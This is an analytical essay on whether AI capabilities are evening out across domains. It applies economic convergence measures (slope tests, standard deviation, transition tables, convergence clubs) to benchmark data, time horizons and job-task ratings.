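If any domain scores exactly zero, the geometric and harmonic means are zero whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati prevents this by replacing zeros with one millionth, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Treating GPT-5's memory storage as 1% instead of one millionth raises its coherence-based score from 24% to about 36%, though no memory test could reliably tell those two storage levels apart.

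Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a memory storage score of 30%. Given the published domain scores, this would add 3 points out of 100 to the overall score but more than double the coherence-based score, to about 54%. It would also return the standard deviation to its GPT-4 level. Both measures respond strongly to memory storage, but the coherence-based score does so partly because of an arbitrary constant.

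Fourati's second example covers 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, including science questions, coding, reading charts and operating a computer screen. Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on the coherence-based measure. Scores for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmarks allow both convergence tests to be run, and the result is very different from the one for the ten domains.

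| | Ten domains, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 17 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| R² | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Initial standard deviation | 27% of full marks | 30% of full marks |
| Final standard deviation | 31% of full marks | 22% of full marks |
| Pitman-Morgan p-value | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The slopes are nearly the same, but the spread shrank among the 17 benchmarks and grew among the ten domains because R² was higher for the benchmarks. Low-scoring benchmarks gained more fairly consistently, while some low-scoring domains gained a great deal and others nothing. The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where the score rose from 11.4% to 72.7%. Without that benchmark, the standard deviation still falls from 28.4 to 22.3 points. It also falls in log-odds, from 1.96 to 1.16, so the maximum possible score does not explain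 the convergence.

This is sigma-convergence among these 17 benchmarks, but they cover a narrower range of abilities than the ten-domain framework. Google chose the benchmarks to present its new model, and none of them measures whether a system can store new memories over days or weeks. The framework includes that ability, and without it, the framework's spread would also have fallen slightly.

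## What do other measurements say about whether AI domains are evening out?

The ten-domain profile became slightly more uneven between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while scores on the 17 benchmarks moved closer together between two Google models. Other measurements can help settle which result is more typical only if they give levels for several domains, in the same unit, on at least two dates. Few published data sets meet all these conditions. Those that measure task lengths or compare AI scores with human scores come closest.

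### Task length as a common unit

METR describes what an AI system can do by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% success. An hour of work is an hour in any domain, so horizons provide the common unit that test scores lack. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long people need for each task. It assumed that success becomes less likely at a steady rate as tasks get longer:

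log-odds of success = k · log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's horizon, and k is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, which is a 50% chance. For multiple-choice tests, the model also allows for guessing. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and k. In those cases METR set k to 0.6, the average for its own software tasks, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

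| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Self-driving | Estimated by a separate method | Doubles about every 20 months |

Economists compare incomes in logarithms, and horizons should be compared the same way because they grow by doubling. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than another's is 5.6 doublings behind. If both double every four months, it stays 5.6 doublings behind, and the standard deviation of the two logarithms stays at 2.8 doublings. Computer use therefore showed neither beta-convergence nor sigma-convergence. At that pace, 5.6 doublings take 23 months, which agrees with METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind.

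Measured in minutes, the same figures look like rapid divergence. If horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes both double every four months, they reach 800 and 16 minutes after a year, and the gap between them grows from 98 minutes to 784. A domain can also become far more useful without catching up. An agent that can handle 16-minute jobs on a computer is worth much more to an office than one that can handle only 2-minute jobs, even if the horizon for software agents is still 50 times as long.

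Self-driving improved more slowly than the other domains. Its time horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year, compared with three times a year for a domain that doubles every four months. The ratio between the two horizons therefore changes by a factor of about five (2^2.4) each year. The two domains diverge if self-driving already has the shorter horizon, but if it starts with the longer one, they converge until the other domain overtakes it and then diverge. METR derived the self-driving figures from Tesla data using a different method from the other domains, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the levels.

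The evidence on lagging domains is thin. METR had only OSWorld to represent domains with short horizons, and it could not tell whether such domains would see "catch-up growth or stagnation". OSWorld's creators had attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking was the main obstacle, one technical fix could have raised the horizon a lot. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text, so clicking may not be the only obstacle.

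Some domains have no meaningful horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but video length is a poor measure of the work involved, since a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on a test that marks the relevant footage, and found that success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of that footage doubled, a decline it could not distinguish from zero. METR left video out of its main comparison. A common unit is of little help in comparing domains if it excludes those that don't fit, because AI could be unusually strong or weak in them.

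A horizon also doesn't show unevenness within a domain, because tasks that take an expert a similar amount of time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI system. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

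### Computer use since 2025

OSWorld has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software, such as editing files or moving data between applications. Computer science students complete about 72% of them, with a median time of roughly two minutes per task. The best AI score rose to 66.3% by the end of 2025 and has since passed the students' score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark team's official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.

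A rough version of METR's conversion helps estimate how much of this gain could be catch-up. If every OSWorld task took a person two minutes and k were 0.6, a score of 66.3% would correspond to a horizon of 4.4 minutes, and 86.0% to 16 minutes. That is 1.9 doublings in about eight months, or about one every four months. If software horizons kept doubling every four months over the same period, the ratio between the two domains' horizons did not change, even though computer use went from below the human baseline to well above it.

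This calculation is rough because it assumes the steepness k instead of estimating it, and treats the verified results as continuous with the older ones. Real tasks vary in length, which would make the number of doublings somewhat higher. A horizon of 16 minutes is also far longer than the typical OSWorld task, and METR warns of large errors when the estimated horizon is far from a benchmark's median task length.

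The software side of the ratio has become harder to measure too. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On the same page, METR refers readers to the July 2025 comparison for other domains. Once the leading domain's horizon exceeds what the tasks can measure, it may appear to stand still while the lagging domain rises.

Evaluators have introduced OSWorld 2.0, on which scores started lower. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 46.7%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, in tests that simulate the delays of real use. Steel.dev, a site that collects results for AI agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when only completed tasks count. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading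 for that run, so its scores are not directly comparable with the official ones.

The same model's score on OSWorld 2.0 differs by 36 points between partial and full credit, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1. An analyst who included OSWorld 2.0 in a capability profile could therefore make computer use look like a moderate or a severe weakness, depending on which score they used.

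AI kept improving at mathematics as it improved at computer use. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a test of research-level mathematics, the best score was 31.3% at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. This rise of 67 points is more than three times the 20 points that Fable 5 added on OSWorld, but it does not establish that mathematics pulled further ahead, because the percentages are not on the same scale. FrontierMath is a much harder test of mathematics than OSWorld is of computer use.

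### Scores relative to human performance

Stanford HAI's human baselines provide another common scale. The survey has enough figures to follow five benchmarks over roughly the same period. Most of the starting scores date from 2024, but the first GAIA score is from January 2025. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing and handling files. The survey gives no exact date for OSWorld's starting score of 12%.

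| Benchmark | Earlier score, % of human baseline | 2025 score, % of human baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 108 | 115 | 7 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from videos) | 88 | 89 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 22 | 81 | 59 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 17 | 92 | 75 |

The SWE-bench figures are approximate. A new calculation from these numbers gives a slope b of −0.77 with an R² of 0.92, and the standard deviation falls from 36 to 12 points, so beta-convergence and sigma-convergence are both strong. The upper limit on scores doesn't explain this. For the four benchmarks with raw scores at both dates, the standard deviation of the gap between AI and human scores still halves when measured in log-odds, from 1.8 to 0.9.

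The flat result for Video-MMMU probably understates progress, because the 2025 entries in Stanford HAI's chart include no new models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Without that benchmark, the standard deviation falls by almost the same amount. The human baselines are a more serious problem. GPQA's comes from experts and OSWorld's from students, so 100% means a different level of performance on each test.

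The table omits analogue clock reading, the survey's best-known example of a weakness, because comparable data exist for only one date. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, answered 50.6% correctly, or 56% of the human baseline. (The survey's list of highlights gives 50.1%.) An earlier study tested seven models on 62 clock images, and the best scored 22.6%, but it used a different test, so that score cannot serve as ClockBench's starting point.

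Including clock reading would still not reverse the result. With clock reading at 56% in the final year, the standard deviation across the six benchmarks would be 18. It would have started at 32 or more, whatever score between zero and 56% one assumes for clock reading at the earlier date. A sixth domain that stayed at zero, as memory storage did in the ten-domain profile, would matter far more, because the standard deviation would then have fallen only from 39 to 37. Most of the apparent evening out therefore depends on leaving out any domain where AI has made no progress.

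The popular contrast between olympiad mathematics and clock reading also combines different systems. Gemini Deep Think won the gold medal, while GPT-5.4 holds the best clock score. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the Arena ranking in the same month, read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. Taking the best score on every test describes what someone with access to all the models could do. The resulting profile looks more even than a single system's when each model is weak where another is strong.

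When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Stanford HAI also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 5,000 artificial clock images. The model improved on familiar styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on designs with distorted dials or thinner hands.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

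Benchmark designers seldom choose tests to represent the economy. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, instead started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the tasks on which a language model could plausibly cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and wrote realistic examples of them with the help of GPT-5. They then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

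People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The data cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Overall, 60% of the answers were acceptable, and 27% were better than the work of an average employee.

The share of acceptable answers puts very different kinds of work on a common scale. Across 22 job families, it ranged from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks covered only the written part of the job. But these figures combine models from a span of more than two years, so they cannot show whether the gaps between job families changed.

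Mertens and colleagues also compared older with newer models in each job family, using only tasks that both had attempted. All but a few families improved by a similar amount. They published the comparison as a chart without the underlying numbers, so readers can rule out a dramatic change in the spread but can't calculate a standard deviation.

They mainly wanted to know whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", where models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide", where they gradually improve at most tasks. They found a rising tide. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and by 0.28 for models from 2025. The newer models did better on both short and long tasks by nearly the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between the two kinds of task did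 not close.

Success fell by 0.23 per tenfold increase in task length for models with up to 100 billion parameters, and by 0.32 for larger ones. Size helped most on short tasks, where success was already more likely. Making models bigger would therefore widen the gap between short and long tasks if nothing else changed, but other improvements in the newer models seem to have offset this.

The same data show a problem with comparing growth in time horizons. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds much faster than the gain in acceptable answers. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% to just over 70% between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Both figures come from the same equation:

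doubling time = 0.301 × (decline in log-odds per tenfold length) / (gain in log-odds per year)

The number 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. With a decline of 0.308 and a yearly gain of 0.411, the doubling time is 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original software data and found a decline of 1.08. With that steeper decline, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon only every nine and a half months.

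So two domains can improve equally in log-odds while their horizons grow at very different rates. Success rates could also be improving unequally in software and computer use, where METR found equal growth in horizons. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Reporting both horizon growth and the change in success rates is safer for judging convergence.

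Their data cover a narrower range of abilities than the ten-domain profile. Every prompt had to contain all the information needed for the task, and the answers were text of no more than 700 words. The tasks don't test whether a model can operate software, interpret an image or remember what it learned last week. Models could therefore improve broadly at written work without making any progress in those abilities.

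### Ability scores that do not share a scale

Some researchers estimate abilities with item response models, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams, instead of counting correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses one each for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The log-odds of a correct answer are α(C − D), as in Ho and colleagues' single scale, but here each question has its own difficulty D and α.

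From 2023 to early 2026, the highest estimated capability in science rose from −0.91 to 1.76, and the highest in mathematics rose from −1.85 to 1.68. The gap between the two domains therefore appears to have shrunk from 0.94 to 0.08, which would suggest sigma-convergence.

That subtraction is meaningless. Adding 2 to every capability and every difficulty in mathematics leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted answers stay the same. But mathematics would then have risen from 0.15 to 3.68, and its lead over science would have grown from 1.06 to 1.92. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions the same. The researchers placed models from different dates on a common scale within each domain but not across domains, so these estimates can't be used to calculate a spread across the four.

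The figures allow comparisons of a domain with its own past. In mathematics, the best capability rose by 0.88 between the first and second halves of 2025, then by only 0.04 in early 2026. In coding, it rose by 0.25 and then by 0.79. The ratio between two gains in the same domain doesn't depend on the unit, so we can say that progress slowed in mathematics and sped up in coding. The sample for this period consists mostly of models with openly downloadable weights, chosen to cover a range of capabilities, so the most advanced systems may have followed a different course. The figures also don't show which domain was ahead.

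An index with several axes has a similar limitation. It can describe an uneven profile, which a single-axis index such as the standard Epoch Capabilities Index cannot. It treats each benchmark as drawing on a different mixture of abilities, and an analyst can enter groups of people as additional test-takers. The best models might then rank above experts on one axis and below them on another, which would be good evidence of jaggedness at one date. But ranks don't measure the size of the gaps, and one unit on an axis for scientific knowledge need not equal one unit on an axis for abstract puzzles. To test for sigma-convergence, one could express each model's position in units of the gap between average people and experts on the same axis, much as Morris and colleagues' index J uses the human standard deviation. The result would then depend on how well the human groups had been measured at both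 dates.

Correlations between domains don't show whether AI capabilities are evening out. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but each model can still be much better in some domains than in others. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 in vision and 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics. The correlation between the domains is 1, yet every model scores 50 points lower in vision. A correlation depends on how far each score is from its own domain's average, so the difference between the averages doesn't affect it. Subtracting 30 points from every mathematics score would reduce the gap to 20 points and leave the correlation at 1.

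### Where the data sets agree

In both the five benchmarks with human baselines and the 17 from Google's evaluation of Gemini, the low scores rose most and the spread fell sharply, in log-odds as well as in points. The two sets are not independent evidence, since both consist of tests that developers watch closely and both give substantial weight to work with software and computers. Neither includes an ability like memory storage, which decided the result for the ten domains.

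METR's time horizons and the ratings of job tasks suggest that gaps between domains persisted while every domain improved. This is consistent with the human-baseline figures for computer use, despite the apparent conflict, because AI scores on OSWorld could approach and then pass the students' score on two-minute tasks while software agents moved on to tasks many times longer. The four-domain ability estimates, the OSWorld 2.0 scores and the contrast between olympiad medals and clock reading can't settle whether the domains are evening out, because each lacks a second date, a common scale or both.

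## What does faster growth from behind tell us, if not that gaps are closing?

Faster growth from behind can show how units move within a distribution, even if the distribution stays just as wide. This matters to anyone planning around a particular weakness. A hospital that keeps people on a task because AI does it badly needs to know whether AI will still do it badly in two years, and the standard deviation across all domains doesn't show that.

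### Sala-i-Martin's defence

Sala-i-Martin accepts that beta-convergence doesn't imply a shrinking spread, but defends it as the answer to a different question. In his basketball example, the spread of rankings cannot change, but a league can still ask whether the draft, which gives weak teams an early choice of new players, helps them become good teams sooner. He notes that a smaller spread would be a strange aim for a league, since with no spread every team would tie for first place. He also asks what lets Barcelona and Real Madrid win most Spanish football titles.

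He applies the same reasoning to countries. If poor countries were going to become rich within a few years, the size of the spread would hardly matter. But his own estimates suggested that catch-up was slow.

The algebra supports him on one point, that the slope measures turnover when the spread is constant. The slope then equals the correlation between starting and final levels, minus 1. It is 0 if no unit moves relative to the average, −1 if starting and final levels are uncorrelated, and −2 if the order reverses completely.

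Regression to the mean makes the slope misleading as evidence about the spread, but useful for forecasting. If low-scoring domains usually move closer to the average, it is reasonable to expect the same of a domain that scores low today. But the forecast is less reliable when the regression line fits the data poorly. For the ten-domain profile, the line predicts a gain of 3.8 points for each of the four domains where GPT-4 scored zero. The actual gains ranged from 0 to 7, and the largest error was for memory storage, which did not improve.

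### Quah's reply

In *Empirics for Economic Growth and Convergence*, Quah (1995) objected that a regression slope describes only average behaviour. To tell whether the poor are catching up with the rich, we need to know how one part of the distribution moves relative to another. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes for the same four domains.

| Domain | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
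| Visual processing | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Memory | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Coding | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 90 | 70 |

In both outcomes, the slope is −0.2, R² is 0.1, and the standard deviation stays at 22.4. In outcome A, visual processing overtakes memory and is no longer the weakest domain. In outcome B, visual processing is still the weakest, and the slope is negative only because coding overtakes mathematics. Neither test distinguishes the two outcomes, though anyone who depends on AI vision would need to plan differently for each.

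Quah had a similar complaint about sigma-convergence. He described two worlds with the same constant standard deviation. In one, economies keep overtaking each other, and in the other the rich stay rich and the poor stay poor. Sala-i-Martin's measure, the slope, has some value here because it is negative in the first world and zero in the second, but it can't show which economies moved.

Quah also doubted the estimated speeds of catch-up, which the defence of beta-convergence relies on. He simulated economies whose incomes wandered at random, with no tendency to catch up, and estimated β in the usual way. The average estimate was 3.9% a year with 50 economies followed for 50 years, and 1.6% with 100 economies, close to the famous 2%. The estimates varied so much between simulations that he did not think bias could explain all the published results. But the bias was worst in small samples,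 and with ten economies followed for 40 years the average estimate was 14% a year. A speed of catch-up estimated from ten AI domains is therefore very unreliable.

### Tracking moves between levels

Quah's alternative is to sort units into levels and record how often they move from one level to another. Let p(t) be the list of shares of units at each level at date t, and let M be a table whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of moving from level j to level k. Then

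p(t+1) = p(t)·M

If the probabilities never change, multiplying repeatedly by M gives the shares at any later date, and in a case like Quah's the shares settle at fixed long-run values. He estimated M from the yearly moves of 118 countries between 1962 and 1984.

| Income relative to world average | Share of observations | Chance of staying a year | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a quarter | 17% | 97% | 24% |
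| A quarter to a half | 24% | 92% | 18% |
| A half to the average | 24% | 92% | 16% |
| The average to double | 17% | 94% | 16% |
| More than double | 19% | 99% | 27% |

A country in the poorest group had about a 3% chance of leaving it each year, so a typical stay would last around three decades. In the long run, the middle three groups would shrink from about 64% of countries to 50%, while the poorest and richest groups would grow. Quah called this polarisation. The same method applied to American states showed no build-up at the extremes.

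The projected long-run shares hold only if the probabilities stay constant, and the catch-up among countries since 2000 suggests they have not. A transition table for AI domains would need the same caution, because a single new training method could change the probabilities.

The next table applies the method to the ten-domain profile. A domain counts as low if it scores more than 2 points below the model's own average, and high if more than 2 points above.

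| GPT-4 level | Low in GPT-5 | Middle in GPT-5 | High in GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (4 domains) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle (4 domains) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| High (2 domains) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Reasoning, vision and hearing left the bottom level, but memory storage stayed there. Speed fell to the bottom level because its score did not change while the average rose by 3 points. Mathematics moved from the middle level to the top. Tracking these moves is more useful for planning than the slope or the standard deviation because it shows which weaknesses lasted.

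The table is nearly worthless, however, as an estimate of probabilities. Quah had 2,714 moves to fill 25 cells, while this table has ten moves for nine cells. Three of the four low domains moved up, which is compatible with a true chance of moving up anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The results also depend on the cut-offs. GPT-5 scored 4 in vision, working memory and memory retrieval, just above the limit for the low level, so a grader who took one point off each would have put all three in that level. More test dates would help, but testing ten domains every year for a decade would still give only 100 moves.

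### Domains that approach different levels

Under conditional beta-convergence, each unit closes a fraction β of the distance to its own long-run level xᵢ*, apart from shocks:

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t−1) + β·[xᵢ* − xᵢ(t−1)] + uᵢ(t)

If the long-run levels fall into two groups, economists call those groups convergence clubs. Differences shrink within each club while the clubs move further apart.

Suppose scores in coding and mathematics approach 90 because programs can check the answers, while scores in research planning and writing approach 50. With β at 0.5 and no shocks, the scores change as follows.

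| Domain | Long-run level | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 40 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 |
| Research planning | 50 | 20 | 35 | 42.5 |
| Writing | 50 | 40 | 45 | 47.5 |

Within each club the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then 5. The gap between the club averages grows from 20 to 30 and then 35, and the overall standard deviation rises from 14.1 to 15.8 and then 17.7. Over the first period the slope is −0.5 within each club but exactly zero across all four domains, even though every domain is moving steadily towards its own level.

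The variance can be split into variance between the clubs and variance within them. Here the variance within clubs falls from 100 to 25 while the variance between them rises from 100 to 225, and neither change is visible in the total of 250. An analyst should choose the groups before looking at the final scores, for instance by whether a program can check the answers, because almost any uneven profile will seem to contain two clubs if the domains are sorted by those scores.

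World incomes followed this pattern for a time. Durlauf and Quah (1998), in *The New Empirics of Economic Growth*, compared incomes in 122 countries in the early 1960s and the late 1980s. The 10th percentile fell from 0.22 to 0.15 times the world average, while the 90th rose from 2.7 to 3.08 times. Within the poor and rich clusters, though, countries drew together. The gap between the 15th and 25th percentiles fell from 0.13 to 0.06 times the world average, and the gap between the 85th and 95th fell from 0.98 to 0.59. The American counties may have followed a similar pattern, since most apparently drew together while a rich minority pulled away.

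Clubs also make conditional regressions hard to interpret. In Quah's model, countries join a rich or a poor club, and the rich club then builds up more education and skills. A researcher who holds education constant will find conditional beta-convergence and may conclude that education explains growth, even though club membership explains both. Training effort could play the same role in AI. If developers invest most where training already works well, holding effort constant could make domains seem to converge while the profile splits in two.

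### Reasons to expect lasting gaps

Checkable and open-ended tasks are the most obvious candidates for two convergence clubs. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use for work that has no clear standard of success or takes a long time to judge, such as deciding what to research next. METR's latest tests include some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

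Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on the two kinds of task. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The rejections show a weakness at only one date, so they can't show that the gap is growing.

A growing gap need not be permanent, and Narayanan has written elsewhere that AI might soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgment. Among Japanese prefectures, for example, the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.47 in 1930 to 0.63 in 1940, then fell to 0.29 by 1950. Sala-i-Martin suggests that military spending, which favoured industrial regions over poorer farming ones, may explain the rise. Heavy investment in checkable skills could similarly widen the gaps between AI capabilities for a few years.

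Whether a program can check the answer may not be the only thing that separates tasks AI does well from tasks it does badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of coding agents in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Inference code can usually be tested, so difficulty in checking answers probably doesn't explain that failure rate. These figures, too, come from a single date.

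Unevenness could also persist even if developers favoured no domain. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans assumes that a system knows the right answers at random points along a line of tasks and must interpolate between them. Its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Scaling up adds known points, which narrows the gaps. Gans compares the gaps to bridge spans of 2 and 8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

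Whether this counts as sigma-convergence depends on the scale. The standard deviation of the two spans falls from 3 metres to 1.5, but the longer span is still four times the shorter one, so the spread of their logarithms doesn't change. In the full model, new points land at random and are more likely to land in wide gaps, so the tasks with the largest errors improve most on average, even in proportional terms, while the spread of log errors stays the same. This is beta-convergence without sigma-convergence, the case in Quah's proof.

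Gans's model concerns neighbouring tasks and assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere. He notes that if their density varied, some regions would stay hard even for very large systems. That version comes closer to describing the differences between whole domains, but its prediction depends on where developers add new points.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, gives a more practical reason in *The Shape of AI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Current systems lack lasting memory, and this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. Small weaknesses can also have large effects. In one study he describes, GPT-4.1 helped researchers reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years. The system could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These failures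 made up less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to take part because of them.

Whether AI faces one of Mollick's bottlenecks in a job depends on its lowest score among the abilities the job requires, which neither convergence test measures. If those scores are 90, 90 and 30, raising the first two to 100 widens the spread without removing the bottleneck. Raising all three by 30 points on an unbounded scale might remove it and leave the spread unchanged. The writer Tomas Pueyo, whose opposing view Mollick reports, expects AI to improve so fast that even its relative weaknesses exceed human level. Standard deviation and jaggedness could both still be large then, so Pueyo could be right about AI's usefulness even if the gaps never close.

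### Reasons to expect the gaps to close

Most measured domains are improving, including seven of the ten in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 profile and nearly all the job families in the study of workplace tasks. This suggests that AI is advancing beyond mathematics and code, but broad gains are weak evidence that capabilities are evening out unless the lagging domains gain more.

General methods would narrow the spread if they helped weak domains more than strong ones. This can happen when a strong ability supports a weak one. Mollick's example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, in which a capable language model directs the image model and looks up information. It was much better at pictures containing text and diagrams, and it made new kinds of presentation possible. A central dispute is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. METR's equal growth rates for software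 and computer use don't settle it, because a program can check success in both.

Developers also have a commercial reason to work on weak points. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system, such as an early electricity network. People work hard on such a problem because fixing it lets the system advance. Mollick thinks AI improved quickly at mathematics for this reason, once mathematics had become an obvious obstacle. He expects more of these "lurches", but thinks each one will leave new weaknesses for people to cover.

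### What the arguments predict

| Argument | Beta-convergence | Sigma-convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours checkable tasks | Within each group, but weak or absent across groups | No, while checkable tasks pull ahead |
| Known points are scattered at random | Yes | Only in absolute errors, not in logarithms |
| Developers fix one bottleneck at a time | Yes, through occasional large jumps | Could go either way |
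| General methods help every domain equally | No | No change |
| General methods help weak domains most | Yes, with a high R² | Yes, unless weak domains overshoot |

Several of these arguments predict a negative slope, including some that predict lasting gaps, so finding one doesn't show which argument is right. The arguments differ in how widely gains are spread across the weak domains. Suppose five domains score 20 and five score 80, which gives a standard deviation of 30. If a general method raises all five weak domains by 12 points, the slope is −0.2 and the standard deviation falls to 24. If developers instead raise only one weak domain, by 60 points, the slope is again −0.2, but the standard deviation falls only to 29.4. If they raise that one domain by 75 points, the slope steepens to −0.25 and the standard deviation rises to 30.9.
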